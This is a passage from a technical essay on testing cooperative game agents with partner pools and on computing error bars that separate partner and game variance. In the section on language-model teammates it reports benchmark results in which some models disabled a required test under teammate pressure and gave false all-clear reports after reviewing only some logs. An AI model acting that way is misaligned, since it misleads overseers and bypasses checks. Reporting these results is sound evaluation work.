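Canaan and colleagues suggest how training with rule-based partners can lead to this. IGGI and Outer never play a card that they have only half identified, so giving them a misleading hint does no harm. An agent that trains with them can learn to trust every hint it receives without learning to avoid giving misleading ones. Two such agents then mislead each other when they play together. The agents that trained with only IGGI or only Outer each averaged 0.37 points in self-play, less than the agent that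 trained with Flawed.

The result shows that an agent can average well with seven familiar partners and still score poorly with an eighth. It doesn't show that the learning agent is worse than Piers with strangers in general, because the two self-play scores involve different partners. A copy of Piers is easy to play with, while a copy of the learning agent might confuse any partner. Piers is also already in the pool, so its self-play score of 16.92 is one of the seven scores in its 11.50 average.

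The agent also saw only the current state of the game and the last move, so it had little chance of recognising a partner's habits. It trained for 27.5 million steps, which is only about four million for each partner.

The five agents trained by self-play had the opposite problem, doing well with one another but badly with the pool. The team had chosen Rainbow partly because separate training runs seemed to produce compatible agents, and hoped this meant the agents relied less on arbitrary conventions. The results count against that inference. Separate runs can produce compatible agents because the training method keeps finding the same conventions, which may not work with partners built another way.

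### Scores, rankings and failures

The 2020 tables also allow a fairer test of the pool, because each rule-based agent played with the same five self-play agents and nobody had designed the rule-based agents with these partners in mind. The last column shows the averages of those scores.

| Agent | With the seven rule-based partners | With the five self-play agents |
|---|---|---|
| Piers | 11.50 | 8.13 |
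| Van den Bergh | 11.17 | 7.92 |
| IGGI | 11.01 | 4.20 |
| Outer | 10.20 | 5.70 |
| Internal | 8.79 | 3.40 |
| Flawed | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Legal Random | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The pool predicted the agents' ranking well but their scores poorly. It overestimated the scores of the five competent agents by between 3.25 and 6.81 points. Of the 21 pairs of agents, 20 finished in the predicted order, including nine of the ten pairs of competent agents. The exception was IGGI, which fell behind Outer.

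The gaps between agents' scores were different with the unseen partners. Van den Bergh's lead over IGGI, for example, grew from 0.16 points in the pool to 3.72. Canaan and colleagues point out that Van den Bergh and Piers are the only competent agents in the pool that play cards without being certain they are playable, which probably suits partners that tend to hint at playable cards. IGGI waits for more information. This difference hardly affects the average with the rule-based partners.

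Pool scores also predicted failure poorly. An evaluator who wanted to reject every agent that would average less than five points with the new partners should reject IGGI and Internal and keep Outer. But IGGI's pool average is higher than Outer's, so any pool-score cut-off strict enough to reject IGGI would also reject Outer.

A ranking is the easiest of these forecasts to get right because it stays the same when all the scores fall by a similar amount. Forecasting the scores themselves also requires knowing how capable the new partners are. An evaluator can forecast a failure only if the pool includes a partner that triggers it and the evaluator looks at that partner's scores separately.

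This test is limited because the five self-play agents came from one training method and behave much alike, so they amount to little more than one new kind of partner. The pool averages also include games between each agent and a copy of itself, although leaving those games out doesn't change the ranking of the five competent agents.

### Why selection weakens a test

The rule-based agents in that comparison had not been adjusted to score well with this pool, apart from whatever tuning their designers did by hand. The Van den Bergh agent's designers tuned it in self-play. Most reported agents have been through much more selection, including the one that Canaan and colleagues evolved in 2018, whose final score was measured with its training partners.

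Selection introduces two kinds of error. Some candidates win because they had lucky deals, which the 2018 team corrected for by testing the winner in new games. Others win because they happen to suit the partners in the pool. New games with those partners can't correct for this, because the winner still suits them.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Divide an agent's expected score with a partner into two parts:

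s(a, p) = g(a) + h(a, p)

g(a) is agent a's average score over the whole target population, and h(a, p) is how far above or below g(a) it scores with partner p. If the agent plays enough games with a pool of J partners that luck no longer matters, its pool average is g(a) plus the mean of the J values of h.

Suppose candidates differ in g with a standard deviation of σ, the values of h have a standard deviation of τ, both follow normal distributions, and the pool is a random sample of the target population. The share of the winner's lead that should survive with new partners is then

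σ² ÷ (σ² + τ² ÷ J).

For example, if σ is 0.5 points, τ is 1.5 points and J is 7, the share is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 2.25 ÷ 7), or 44%. The table shows how far the best candidate should score above the average candidate.

| Candidates compared | Winner's lead with the pool | Winner's lead with new partners | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.16 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 2.45 | 1.07 | 1.38 |

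Searching through more candidates still finds a better agent, so selecting agents by pool score is a reasonable way to build one. But the pool score exaggerates the improvement, increasingly so as the number of candidates grows. With 28 partners instead of seven, 76% of the lead would carry over to unseen partners. These percentages can't be applied to the 2018 agent, because a genetic algorithm doesn't draw its candidates independently and the seven Hanabi partners weren't a random sample. They still show why an agent found by a long search with few partners needs a separate test.

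Selection can also happen without an algorithm. The 2018 organisers ran a website where entrants could test their agents with a fixed set of partners, different from the final set, on new deals every half hour. An entrant who kept the version that scored best there was selecting on that pool. A research field does the same when each group publishes only the methods that do well on a shared suite.

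### Leaving out partners and families

The usual remedy is to keep some partners out of training and selection. A pool of seven is too small to spare many, but an evaluator can take turns:

1. Set one partner aside.
2. Train or select an agent with the other six, without using any score from the missing partner.
3. Test the finished agent with the missing partner.
4. Repeat until every partner has had a turn, then average the seven results.

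The process produces seven slightly different agents, so their average score measures the training method rather than any one agent. It also takes many more games. With the 2018 settings, each run with six partners would take 48 million games, and all seven would take 336 million, compared with 56 million for the original run. This is feasible because the hand-written partners are fast.

The 2020 experiments by Canaan and colleagues included a more extreme version, in which each agent trained with a single partner. The table covers the five competent partners and gives each agent's average score with the four it did not train with.

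| Training partner | Score with that partner | Average with the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Van den Bergh | 15.92 | 10.12 |
| Piers | 15.21 | 9.35 |
| IGGI | 11.01 | 4.30 |
| Internal | 9.27 | 9.78 |
| Outer | 8.42 | 6.59 |

The agent that trained with IGGI looks better than the one that trained with Internal when each plays with its training partner, but it scores less than half as much with other partners. Part of the difference comes from the partners, since Internal is a weak partner for everyone and the agent that trained with it moved on to better ones. But partner quality can't explain why the agent that trained with IGGI did so badly with Outer, Van den Bergh and Piers, because the other agent scored between 8.19 and 10.10 points with the same three.

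Leaving out one partner at a time is too easy a test if a similar agent stays in the pool. The agent that trained with Van den Bergh averaged 13.17 points with IGGI and Piers, which resemble its training partner, but 7.06 with Internal and Outer, the two agents based on Osawa's designs. Internal and Outer are somewhat weaker partners in general, but the rule-based Van den Bergh agent scores only 2.75 points less with them than with IGGI and Piers, while the trained agent scores 6.11 less. An evaluator who had set aside only IGGI would have seen a score of 14.91 and greatly overestimated how well the trained agent plays with less similar partners.

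The solution is to leave out whole families of partners. For the 2017 pool, one family could be IGGI, Piers and Van den Bergh, and another Internal and Outer, with Flawed and Legal Random each forming their own. Partners can reasonably be grouped together if they share authors, code or training methods, or if the same agents score well with both. The pool can establish little when grouped this way, because it has only four families, and two of them are families with which almost no agent scores any points under strict scoring.

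Held-out partners no longer provide a fair test once someone uses their scores to improve the agent, so *JaxAHT* tunes each method on a separate set. A pool of seven is too small to divide into sets for training, tuning and testing. Melting Pot 2.0, a suite of multi-agent games that includes both cooperation and conflicts of interest, works on a larger scale. According to *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, it places agents in populations of unfamiliar agents in more than 250 scenarios across more than 50 games.

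### From one training method to another

Researchers who train their partners can also choose how different the unseen ones should be. The smallest difference is a new random seed. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) tested the next smallest, a new implementation of the same training method. For example, two companies that build agents from the same published description will make different choices about details it leaves open.

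The team made 22 versions of Other-Play for the cooperative game Yokai by varying details such as the neural network type, number of layers and learning-rate schedule. They trained each version with eight seeds and discarded 11 whose agents did badly in self-play. Pairs of agents from the same version but different seeds averaged 4.89 points (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17), and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94).

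In this case, pool scores predicted results with unseen artificial partners almost exactly. But the evidence comes from one game and one training method, and a single team wrote all the versions. Versions written by independent teams might differ more, especially if the teams interpreted an ambiguous instruction differently. The result also applies only to the half of the versions that passed the self-play check.

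Switching to partners trained by a different method is a larger change. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) observes that research on playing with strangers has concentrated on partners trained by the same algorithm. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, instead tested inter-algorithm cross-play, which pairs agents trained by different methods. They found that Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning, which had done very well with partners trained by the same method, did worse with partners trained by other methods. Off-Belief Learning had scored 23.8 out of 25 in Hanabi when paired with other runs of itself. Lucas and Allen plausibly attribute the drop to the way Off-Belief Learning guides every run to the same policy. This makes the runs compatible, but other methods are unlikely to arrive at that policy, and nothing makes it robust to partners that don't.

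Their own method, Any-Play, trains two agents together. One receives a hidden code and learns a recognisably different style of play for each code. The other has to identify the style from its partner's behaviour and play well with it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where Allen works, reports that the team tested Any-Play with more than 100 unfamiliar Hanabi agents in millions of games. Any-Play scored higher than the other methods when each was paired with partners from different methods.

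Lucas and Allen caution that scores from different pools are not comparable, and that the choice of methods in a pool can favour some entrants. For example, a pool consisting mostly of agents designed to play with strangers might inflate the scores of other agents designed for the same purpose. They therefore also defined a score that uses only partners trained by ordinary methods, which are not designed specifically for play with strangers.

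Pairing agents made by different methods is a harder test than pairing agents made by the same method, but it may not predict results with a third kind of partner. Off-Belief Learning did badly in some of these pairings, yet it was the best two-player baseline in the 2025 tests with proxies trained on human games. MIT Lincoln Laboratory considers scores between methods the best available predictor of play with people, but describes the link between those scores and people's preferences as a hypothesis.

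### From trained partners to heuristic ones

In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, agents learned from records of games with 80 trained teammates in a version of Overcooked where each cook sees only part of the kitchen. The agents then played with hand-written heuristic teammates from four families, with five variants in each. The trained and heuristic teammates typically chose different actions in more than half of the sampled situations.

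The table averages the published scores over six familiar kitchens. Algorithm Distillation learns to imitate how another agent improves during training. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict an expert's action from a record of earlier play. The last column gives the scores of an agent that acts at random.

| Heuristic family | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Random |
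|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes little on its own | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Keeps to its own area | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Follows a fixed sequence of jobs | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Does whatever is most useful | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| Average | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Most of each average comes from the last family, whose members can cook and deliver the soup almost unaided. Even a random partner scores 25.6 points with them. The positive averages are therefore very weak evidence of cooperation and need to be compared with random play.

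The averages also hide a serious failure in one kitchen. With the family of partners that contributes least, the two trained agents scored −18.0 and −23.4, while the random agent scored zero. The game deducts points for wrong deliveries, so the trained agents did more harm than the random agent.

Unfamiliarity may not be the only reason these agents did better with new trained teammates than with heuristic ones, since the heuristic families are also less capable than many trained teammates. Dividing each score by the best possible score with that partner would help separate the effects of unfamiliarity and partner capability.

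### Scripted teammates for language models

Language models now work in teams with other models, and the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark tests them with a modern kind of heuristic partner. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark. Its 240 tasks, 160 public and 80 private, cover eight aspects of teamwork.

In each task, the tested model joins a small team that includes a scripted teammate. This teammate causes a problem, for example by pressing the model to skip a safety check or by withholding an important fact. The teammate's lines are fixed, but other language models label each of the tested model's replies, for instance as complying or objecting, and the label determines which line comes next. The benchmark counts a task only if the model can solve it alone when given all the facts, so that a low score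 reflects poor teamwork rather than a lack of ability.

Wu and colleagues tested 25 configurations of 19 models, some of them at two levels of reasoning effort. Public and private scores differed by an average of 2.7 points out of 100. The public and private rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.87. This measure is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they reverse, so about 280 of the 300 pairs of configurations kept their order.

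The scores did not fall systematically on the private tasks either. Of the 18 models tested at their default settings, ten did better on the private tasks and eight on the public ones. Gemini 4 Argon, which led on the public tasks with 78.7, came third on the private ones with 72.7, behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The private scores are uncertain by about six points, which is enough to account for that change.

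This is good evidence that the public tasks predict both scores and rankings on new tasks of the same kind. The private tasks use the same eight types of problem and the same style of scripted teammate, so they test generalization within a known family of tasks more than to a new one. The comparison also provides little evidence about the effects of selection, because developers had had little time to tune their models to the public tasks. If they start tuning, the first sign would be a widening gap between public and private scores.

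The researchers also varied the teams themselves, and here the standard tests were much less informative. Leading models pass at least 93% of the standard tests on resisting unsafe requests and on reporting misconduct. But in a software task, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to switch off a required test in 22% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 43% to 48% when four or more teammates backed the request. With fifteen neutral teammates the rate was only 8%, so team size alone did not cause the increase.

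The change was even larger when models checked their teammates' work. One teammate had deleted log entries to hide a forbidden edit, and the tested model had to review everyone's logs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 never gave a false all-clear with one or four teammates. With sixteen, they did so in 74% of runs, making claims about every log after opening only some. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol opened all sixteen logs every time.

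All four models had scored 100% on the standard misconduct tests, so no one could have predicted from those scores which of them would fail. More tasks with the same small teams would have made the scores more precise without revealing the difference between the models. That difference appeared only when Wu and colleagues varied the number of teammates.

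## What the error bar should cover

Canaan and colleagues reported in 2018 that their evolved agent averaged 11.65 points with the seven rule-based partners, with a standard error of 0.02. Their competition entry then averaged 12.85, 60 standard errors higher, with a partly different set of seven. The 0.02 may still have been calculated correctly. This kind of standard error shrinks as the number of games grows, and the agent had played 56,000. But playing more games with one set of partners can't show how much the average would change with another set.

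### Variance from partners and variance from games

Suppose a tested agent plays K games with each of J partners. Its score in any one game is the sum of three parts:

score = overall average + partner effect + game effect

The overall average is the agent's expected score over the population the partners come from. The partner effect is how far above or below that average the agent scores with a given partner in the long run. The game effect is the luck of the cards and of any random choices. B is the variance of the partner effects, and G is the variance of the game effects.

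The pool average contains the mean of J partner effects and the mean of J × K game effects. The mean of n independent values has a variance n times smaller than a single value, and the variances of independent parts add up. Therefore:

variance of the pool average = B ÷ J + G ÷ (J × K)

The standard error is the square root of this. Playing more games with the same partners increases K, which shrinks only the game term. Adding partners shrinks both terms.

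The table shows the result for B = 42.8, the value for the winner of the 2018 competition, and G = 9. With G = 9, scores with a given partner have a standard deviation of 3 points, somewhat more than the about 2 points that Walton-Rivers and colleagues measured in 2017 for Internal and Outer in self-play.

| Partners | Games with each | Total games | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 70 | 2.50 |
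| 7 | 100 | 700 | 2.48 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 7,000 | 2.47 |
| 70 | 100 | 7,000 | 0.78 |
| 700 | 10 | 7,000 | 0.25 |

Increasing the number of games from 70 to 7,000 reduces the standard error by only 1% if there are still seven partners, but by 90% if the games are spread over 700 partners.

The same split applies to tests of language models. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats a test's questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. Asking a model the same question several times reduces the random variation in its answers but not the variation between questions. In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong and there are questions of every difficulty from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. In the Hanabi example, repeated games with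 the same partners could cut the variance by at most 9 ÷ 51.8, or 17%.

### When the partner term belongs in the error

Whether to include the partner term, B ÷ J, depends on what the evaluator claims. If the claim is about the agent's score with exactly these seven partners, the choice of partners adds no error, so only the game term counts. If the claim is about new partners of the same kind, the seven are a sample, and the error bar should also include the partner term. Statisticians call the partners a fixed effect in the first case and a random effect in the second.

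Herbert Clark described this problem in psychology in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973). He argued that experimenters treated their participants, but not the words they showed them, as a sample from a larger population. A result could therefore be statistically significant but hold only for the words tested. Clark wanted researchers to treat the words as a sample too.

The error bar on a claim about new partners should include the partner term, even though evaluators choose their partners instead of drawing them at random, just as experimenters choose their words. The term measures how uncertain the forecast would be even if the choice had been as good as a random draw. A biased choice adds a further error that no formula can estimate from the scores.

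In an intermediate case, the target population is a known list of N partners and the evaluator tests a random J of them. The partner term is then close to (1 − J ÷ N) × B ÷ J, which falls to zero when the evaluator tests the whole list.

### Seven scores from the 2018 competition

Walton-Rivers and colleagues published the competition entries' averages with each of the seven secret partners, without error bars. Each average comes from 1,000 games.

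| Partner | Goodman's tree search | Evolved rule list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | 4.61 | 3.01 | +1.60 |
| Evolved | 18.71 | 18.06 | +0.65 |
| Piers | 18.09 | 17.57 | +0.52 |
| Van den Bergh | 17.54 | 17.10 | +0.44 |
| Flawed | 3.48 | 3.31 | +0.17 |
| IGGI | 17.15 | 17.20 | −0.05 |
| Internal | 13.10 | 13.72 | −0.62 |
| Mean | 13.24 | 12.85 | +0.39 |
| Standard deviation | 6.54 | 6.77 | 0.68 |

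The simplest way to estimate the error for new partners is to treat the seven averages as seven data points. Their standard deviation includes both partner effects and the remaining game luck, so estimating B and G separately is unnecessary. For the winner, the standard error is 6.54 ÷ √7 = 2.47.

A 95% interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. With only seven data points, the standard deviation is uncertain too, and the t distribution allows for this with a larger multiplier of 2.45. The interval for the winner's average with new partners therefore runs from 7.2 to 19.3. That is too wide to be very useful, and its upper end is higher than the winner's score with any of the seven partners.

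The comparison between the two entries is much more precise, because both played with the same partners. Partners that are hard for one entry are hard for the other, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.995. If the entries had played with different partners, the standard error of the lead would have been √(2.47² + 2.56²) = 3.56. With the same partners, the seven differences have a standard deviation of 0.68, so the standard error is 0.68 ÷ √7 = 0.26. Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever two models answer the same questions.

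The 95% interval for the lead of 0.39 runs from −0.25 to 1.02, so the runner-up could be slightly better with new partners. One partner, Handcrafted, accounts for 59% of the lead, which falls to 0.19 without it. Depending on this partner is awkward because the organisers included it as an extreme case.

For these seven partners, however, the winner's lead is secure. If scores in individual games have a standard deviation of 3 points, luck gives the difference between two entries' mean scores a standard error of √(2 × 9 ÷ 7,000) = 0.05, so the lead is more than seven standard errors. Even with a standard deviation of 6 points, it would be almost four standard errors. The organisers were right to name a winner, because a competition only has to rank the entries on the partners it uses. The results are much weaker evidence for someone choosing an agent to play with unfamiliar partners.

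If the true lead is 0.39 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.68, a test with 15 partners has about an even chance of producing a 95% interval that excludes zero. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 27 partners.

These estimates are rough. The standard deviation is based on only seven differences, so its 95% interval runs from 0.44 to 1.51, and the number of partners needed for an 80% chance ranges from about 12 to about 120 over that interval. If the true lead is half as large, the central estimate rises from 27 to about 100. More games with the same seven partners would hardly help, since removing all game luck would only reduce the standard error from 0.259 to 0.254.

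### Three standard errors from the same games

Evaluators often calculate the standard deviation of all the scores together and divide it by the square root of the number of games. This pooled standard error mixes the two kinds of variation. The standard deviation includes the differences between partners, but the division treats every game as if the agent had met a new partner.

The table applies three methods to the winner's 7,000 games, again with a standard deviation of 3 points within each partner's games.

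| Method | Calculation | Standard error | When it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within partners | √(9 ÷ 7,000) | 0.04 | the claim covers only these seven partners |
| Pooled | √((36.7 + 9) ÷ 7,000) | 0.08 | each game has a newly drawn partner |
| Between partners | √(42.8 ÷ 7) | 2.47 | the claim covers new partners, and these seven are a random sample |

The 36.7 in the pooled calculation is the variance of the seven averages, calculated by dividing by seven instead of six. The pooled error is about twice as large as it should be for a claim about these partners and about 30 times too small for a claim about new ones.

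Miller found the same problem, on a smaller scale, in tests where several questions share a text. One reading test, DROP, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Its standard error was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34, about three times as large, when the shared passages were taken into account. A partner in the pool is like a passage with a thousand questions, but the pool has only seven partners, compared with DROP's 588 passages.

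The published Hanabi standard errors appear to be pooled across games. Canaan and colleagues report a standard error of 0.02 both for 8,000 games of mirror play and for 56,000 games with the pool of partners. These figures imply that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points in mirror play and 4.7 with the pool, where the partners differ widely.

The 2017 paper by Walton-Rivers and colleagues also lists the same standard errors, agent by agent, for averages over all 11,200 games and over the 1,600 games with Flawed. These errors range from 0.04 to 0.06. If the scores were equally spread out in both sets, the errors for the smaller set would be √7, or about 2.6, times as large. Scores with a single partner do vary less, so one match could be a coincidence, but since all eleven agents match, it is more likely that somebody copied the column from one table to the other.

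Differences between team sizes can also inflate a pooled error. The competition winner averaged 14.13 points in three-player games and 12.00 in five-player games. Every entry played equally often at each size, so these differences are part of the design, not sampling error. For a claim about the same partners, the evaluator should measure the spread of scores within each combination of partner and team size.

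### Shared deals and repeated games

The within-partner calculation above treats all 7,000 games as independent, but the competition reused deals, as the 2017 experiment did. Each deal appears in 28 of an entry's games, so the luck of the deal averages out over only 250 deals.

If the average scores on different deals have a standard deviation of 1 point, this variation alone contributes 1 ÷ √250 = 0.06 to the winner's standard error, more than the 0.04 from all the other luck in the games. Together they give a standard error of √(0.06² + 0.04²) = 0.07. An evaluator who wants to measure one agent's score precisely should therefore use new deals for each partner, if possible.

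For comparing two agents, it is better to give both the same deals. An unlucky deck lowers both scores, and most of its effect disappears when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. The correct error for a fixed set of partners is also easy to calculate in this case:

1. For each deal, average the difference between the two agents over all 28 games.
2. Find the standard deviation of the 250 results.
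3. Divide it by √250.

This allows for any correlation between games on the same deal without the evaluator having to estimate it.

The 2017 experiment also repeated each deal with the same partner and team size. If neither the tested agent nor its partner makes random choices, the second game repeats the first exactly and adds no information. More generally, two games whose scores have a correlation of ρ provide as much information as 2 ÷ (1 + ρ) independent games, or about 1.33 games when ρ is 0.5.

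*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, makes these corrections for paired questions and repeated answers to the same question, using routines it describes as decades old. It needs a table with a row for each test item, so evaluators who release only averages prevent others from calculating the correct error bar later.

### Choosing among noisy scores

Sampling error also affects which agent an evaluator tests. In the 2018 evolution runs, each candidate's score came from 560 games. If the standard deviation is 3 points, game luck gives such a score a standard error of 3 ÷ √560 ≈ 0.13. Canaan and colleagues show that the best score rose and fell from one generation to the next, and note that an unchanged list of rules could get a different score.

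A standard error of 0.13 matters here because the algorithm picked the best of 200 candidates. If all 200 were equally good and the errors in their scores were independent, the best score would be about 2.75 standard errors, or 0.35 points, above the true value. The final agent improved on Piers by 0.37 points, so a score taken directly from the last generation could have badly exaggerated the improvement.

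Giving every candidate the same deals reduced this exaggeration, and retesting the ten best lists removed most of the rest. Using the same 56,000 games per list both to choose the best of ten and to measure its score would have exaggerated that score by only about 0.02 points on average.

### Training runs

A learning method can produce a different agent on each run. In 2020, Canaan and colleagues' five self-play agents had average scores ranging from 3.69 to 4.67 with the rule-based pool. Luck in the games gave each average a standard error of only about 0.06, so most of that range reflects real differences between the agents.

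A claim about a training method therefore needs another term. With R training runs, each tested with the same J partners for K games:

variance = T ÷ R + B ÷ J + I ÷ (R × J) + G ÷ (R × J × K)

T is the variance in general ability between runs. I is the variance that comes from different runs suiting different partners. As with the partner term, whether to include T depends on the claim.

| Claim | Sources of error to include |
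|---|---|
| This agent, with these partners | games |
| This agent, with new partners | partners, games |
| This training method, with these partners | runs, games |
| This training method, with new partners | runs, partners, games |

In the second row, the variance I is already part of the agent's own partner effects. It belongs with the runs in the third row and with both runs and partners in the fourth.

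The difference matters for the 2018 agent too, because a genetic algorithm would probably find a different list on a second run. The standard error of 0.02 applies only to the list the team selected, so it can't show how well the algorithm would do on average across runs.

### Resampling runs or partners

Many recent papers use the bootstrap instead of a formula. A computer draws a new data set at random from the observed results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the averages serves as the interval. The uncertainty this interval covers depends on what the computer redraws.

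*JaxAHT* tests five training runs of each method and reports 95% bootstrap intervals stratified by teammate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposed this technique for benchmarks with several tasks, resampling the training runs separately for each task. *JaxAHT* uses teammates in place of tasks, so every resampled data set includes each teammate with the same weight. The interval therefore covers new training runs tested with the same partners, the third row of the table above.

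Redrawing runs separately for each task makes sense if each task has its own trained agents. In a partner test, however, one trained agent plays with every partner, so a good run tends to raise the scores with all of them. Redrawing runs separately for each partner removes this correlation and understates the standard error. Suppose five runs differ in general ability with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each plays with seven partners. The correct standard error from this source is 1 ÷ √5 = 0.45, but separate redraws would give about 1 ÷ √35 = 0.17. Redrawing whole runs, with each run's scores for all partners kept together, avoids the problem.

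The reliability of the interval also depends on the number of runs. Agarwal and colleagues checked their intervals by repeatedly drawing small samples from 200 runs of one learning method. The intervals were too narrow with three runs and good with about ten or more, and five runs fall between the two.

To cover new partners, the bootstrap has to resample the partners themselves. For the competition winner, this gives an interval of roughly 8.5 to 17.4, about a quarter narrower than the interval from the t distribution. It is narrower only because the bootstrap's standard error is about 7% too small with seven data points, and because the method, unlike the t distribution, doesn't allow for uncertainty in the standard deviation. If partner scores followed a normal distribution, a nominal 95% interval of this kind would contain the true average only about 88% of the time.

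With only seven partners, the result also depends heavily on individual ones. About 34% of the redrawn pools would leave out Handcrafted, and others would include it two or three times. The interval from these pools for the winner's lead runs from about −0.07 to 0.87, which is close to excluding zero, while the t distribution gives −0.25 to 1.02. But the t interval assumes a roughly normal distribution, and the winner's scores form two groups, with two partners below 5 points and five above 13.

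Neither method can correct for a hand-picked pool. The winner's scores have a standard deviation of 6.5 points mainly because the organisers included two very weak partners, Flawed and Handcrafted. Without them, the standard deviation would be 2.2 and the standard error would fall from 2.47 to 0.99. Both the average and the width of the interval therefore depend on which partners the organisers chose.

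IGGI, Piers and Van den Bergh are closely related agents, so they provide less information about new partners than three unrelated ones would. Averaging the winner's lead over these three and counting them as one partner leaves five data points. The lead is then 0.42, with an interval from −0.58 to 1.42.

*ZSC-Eval* uses more partners, testing five training runs in Overcooked with 20 or 30 partners and 50 games per partner. The 95% interval and the interquartile range that it recommends publishing measure different things. The interval should narrow as the evaluator adds partners, while the range describes how much partners differ and should stabilize.

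In the toolkit's football test, policies from three training runs play with 168 combinations of partners, all drawn from the same six agents. A weak agent affects every combination it belongs to, so an interval for performance with new partners should treat the test as having six partners, not 168.

### A protocol from October 2026

*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong et al., 2026) tests agents in a cooking game where each player sees only a small area around itself. Its method, PIP, trains an agent to estimate where an unseen partner is and what that partner will do next. The protocol is more careful than many. The team uses *ZSC-Eval*'s approach to make 24 candidate partners for each kitchen and select a varied set of 12. Each tested agent plays five games in each of two roles with every partner, or 120 games per kitchen.

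The table compares PIP with the best rival method in each kitchen. The standard error of the lead treats the two published errors as independent.

| Kitchen | PIP | Best rival | Lead | Standard error of lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 249.0 ± 12.2 | 165.5 ± 10.6 | 83.5 | 16.2 |
| Ring | 125.8 ± 5.6 | 77.3 ± 5.9 | 48.5 | 8.1 |
| Hallway | 78.1 ± 5.3 | 61.5 ± 5.1 | 16.6 | 7.4 |
| Forced Coordination | 25.4 ± 8.9 | 24.0 ± 4.3 | 1.4 | 9.9 |

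Yang and colleagues describe the figures as means and standard errors, but don't say whether the errors are over games, partners or training runs. According to a conference checklist reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state this and how they calculated the error.

The size of the errors is a clue to what they were calculated over. If the 8.9 in Forced Coordination were a standard error over 120 games, individual scores would have a standard deviation of 8.9 × √120, or 97 points, around an average of 25. If scores can't be negative, at least one game must then have reached about 400 points, far more than PIP averages in the easiest kitchen. A standard error over 12 partners would imply a standard deviation of 31, which is much more believable. An error over a handful of training runs would also be plausible.

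If the standard errors are over partners, the leads in Open and Ring are convincing, and Forced Coordination is a tie. The lead in Hallway is a little over two standard errors. Every method faced the same 12 partners, so the team could compare two methods more precisely by using the difference in their scores with each partner, as in the competition example.

Two gaps would remain. The paper doesn't give the number of training runs behind each score. If there was only one, the results compare particular trained agents, and part of a lead could be due to a lucky run. The partners are also half of the 24 candidates, chosen for variety rather than at random. Testing all 24 would take 240 games per kitchen instead of 120 and would remove the partner term from the error bar for claims about those candidates, but it wouldn't make them representative of other partners.

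The same paper's study with people handles the error better. Each of 66 participants played one two-minute game with each of three agents, so every game with a given agent had a different partner. The pooled error is therefore the same as the error over partners (J = 66, K = 1). PIP averaged 476.0 points, with a standard error of 22.7, while the other two agents averaged 370.4 and 355.7. The team compared the agents within each participant, which removes differences in general skill between people.

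### An example of a complete report

Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions, and reporting the difference between two models with its own standard error, interval and correlation. In a partner pool, each partner is a cluster. The table below applies this to the top two entries in the 2018 competition, again assuming a standard deviation of 3 points within each partner's games. An evaluator with the original records could measure this standard deviation instead of assuming it.

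| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Tested agents | one fixed version each of Goodman's tree search and the evolved rule list |
| Partners | Flawed, IGGI, Internal, Piers, Van den Bergh, Evolved and Handcrafted, chosen by the organisers |
| Games | 250 deals × 4 team sizes = 1,000 per partner and 7,000 per entry, with the same deals and seats for both entries |
| Scoring | lenient, with equal weight for every partner and team size |
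| Averages | 13.24 and 12.85 |
| Correlation between the entries' partner scores | 0.995 |
| Lead with each partner | Handcrafted +1.60, Evolved +0.65, Piers +0.52, Van den Bergh +0.44, Flawed +0.17, IGGI −0.05, Internal −0.62 |
| Lead with these seven partners | 0.39, standard error 0.05 over games, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.49 |
| Lead with new partners, if these seven were a random sample | 0.39, standard error 0.26 over partners, 95% interval −0.25 to 1.02 (t distribution, 6 degrees of freedom) |
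| Most influential partner | Handcrafted; the lead is 0.19 without it |
| Variation the errors leave out | new training or evolution runs, and partners of a different kind |

If a paper has room for only one sentence, that sentence could be: "The tree search scored 0.39 points more than the rule list with these seven partners (95% interval 0.29 to 0.49), but seven partners are too few to show which would do better with new ones (−0.25 to 1.02)."
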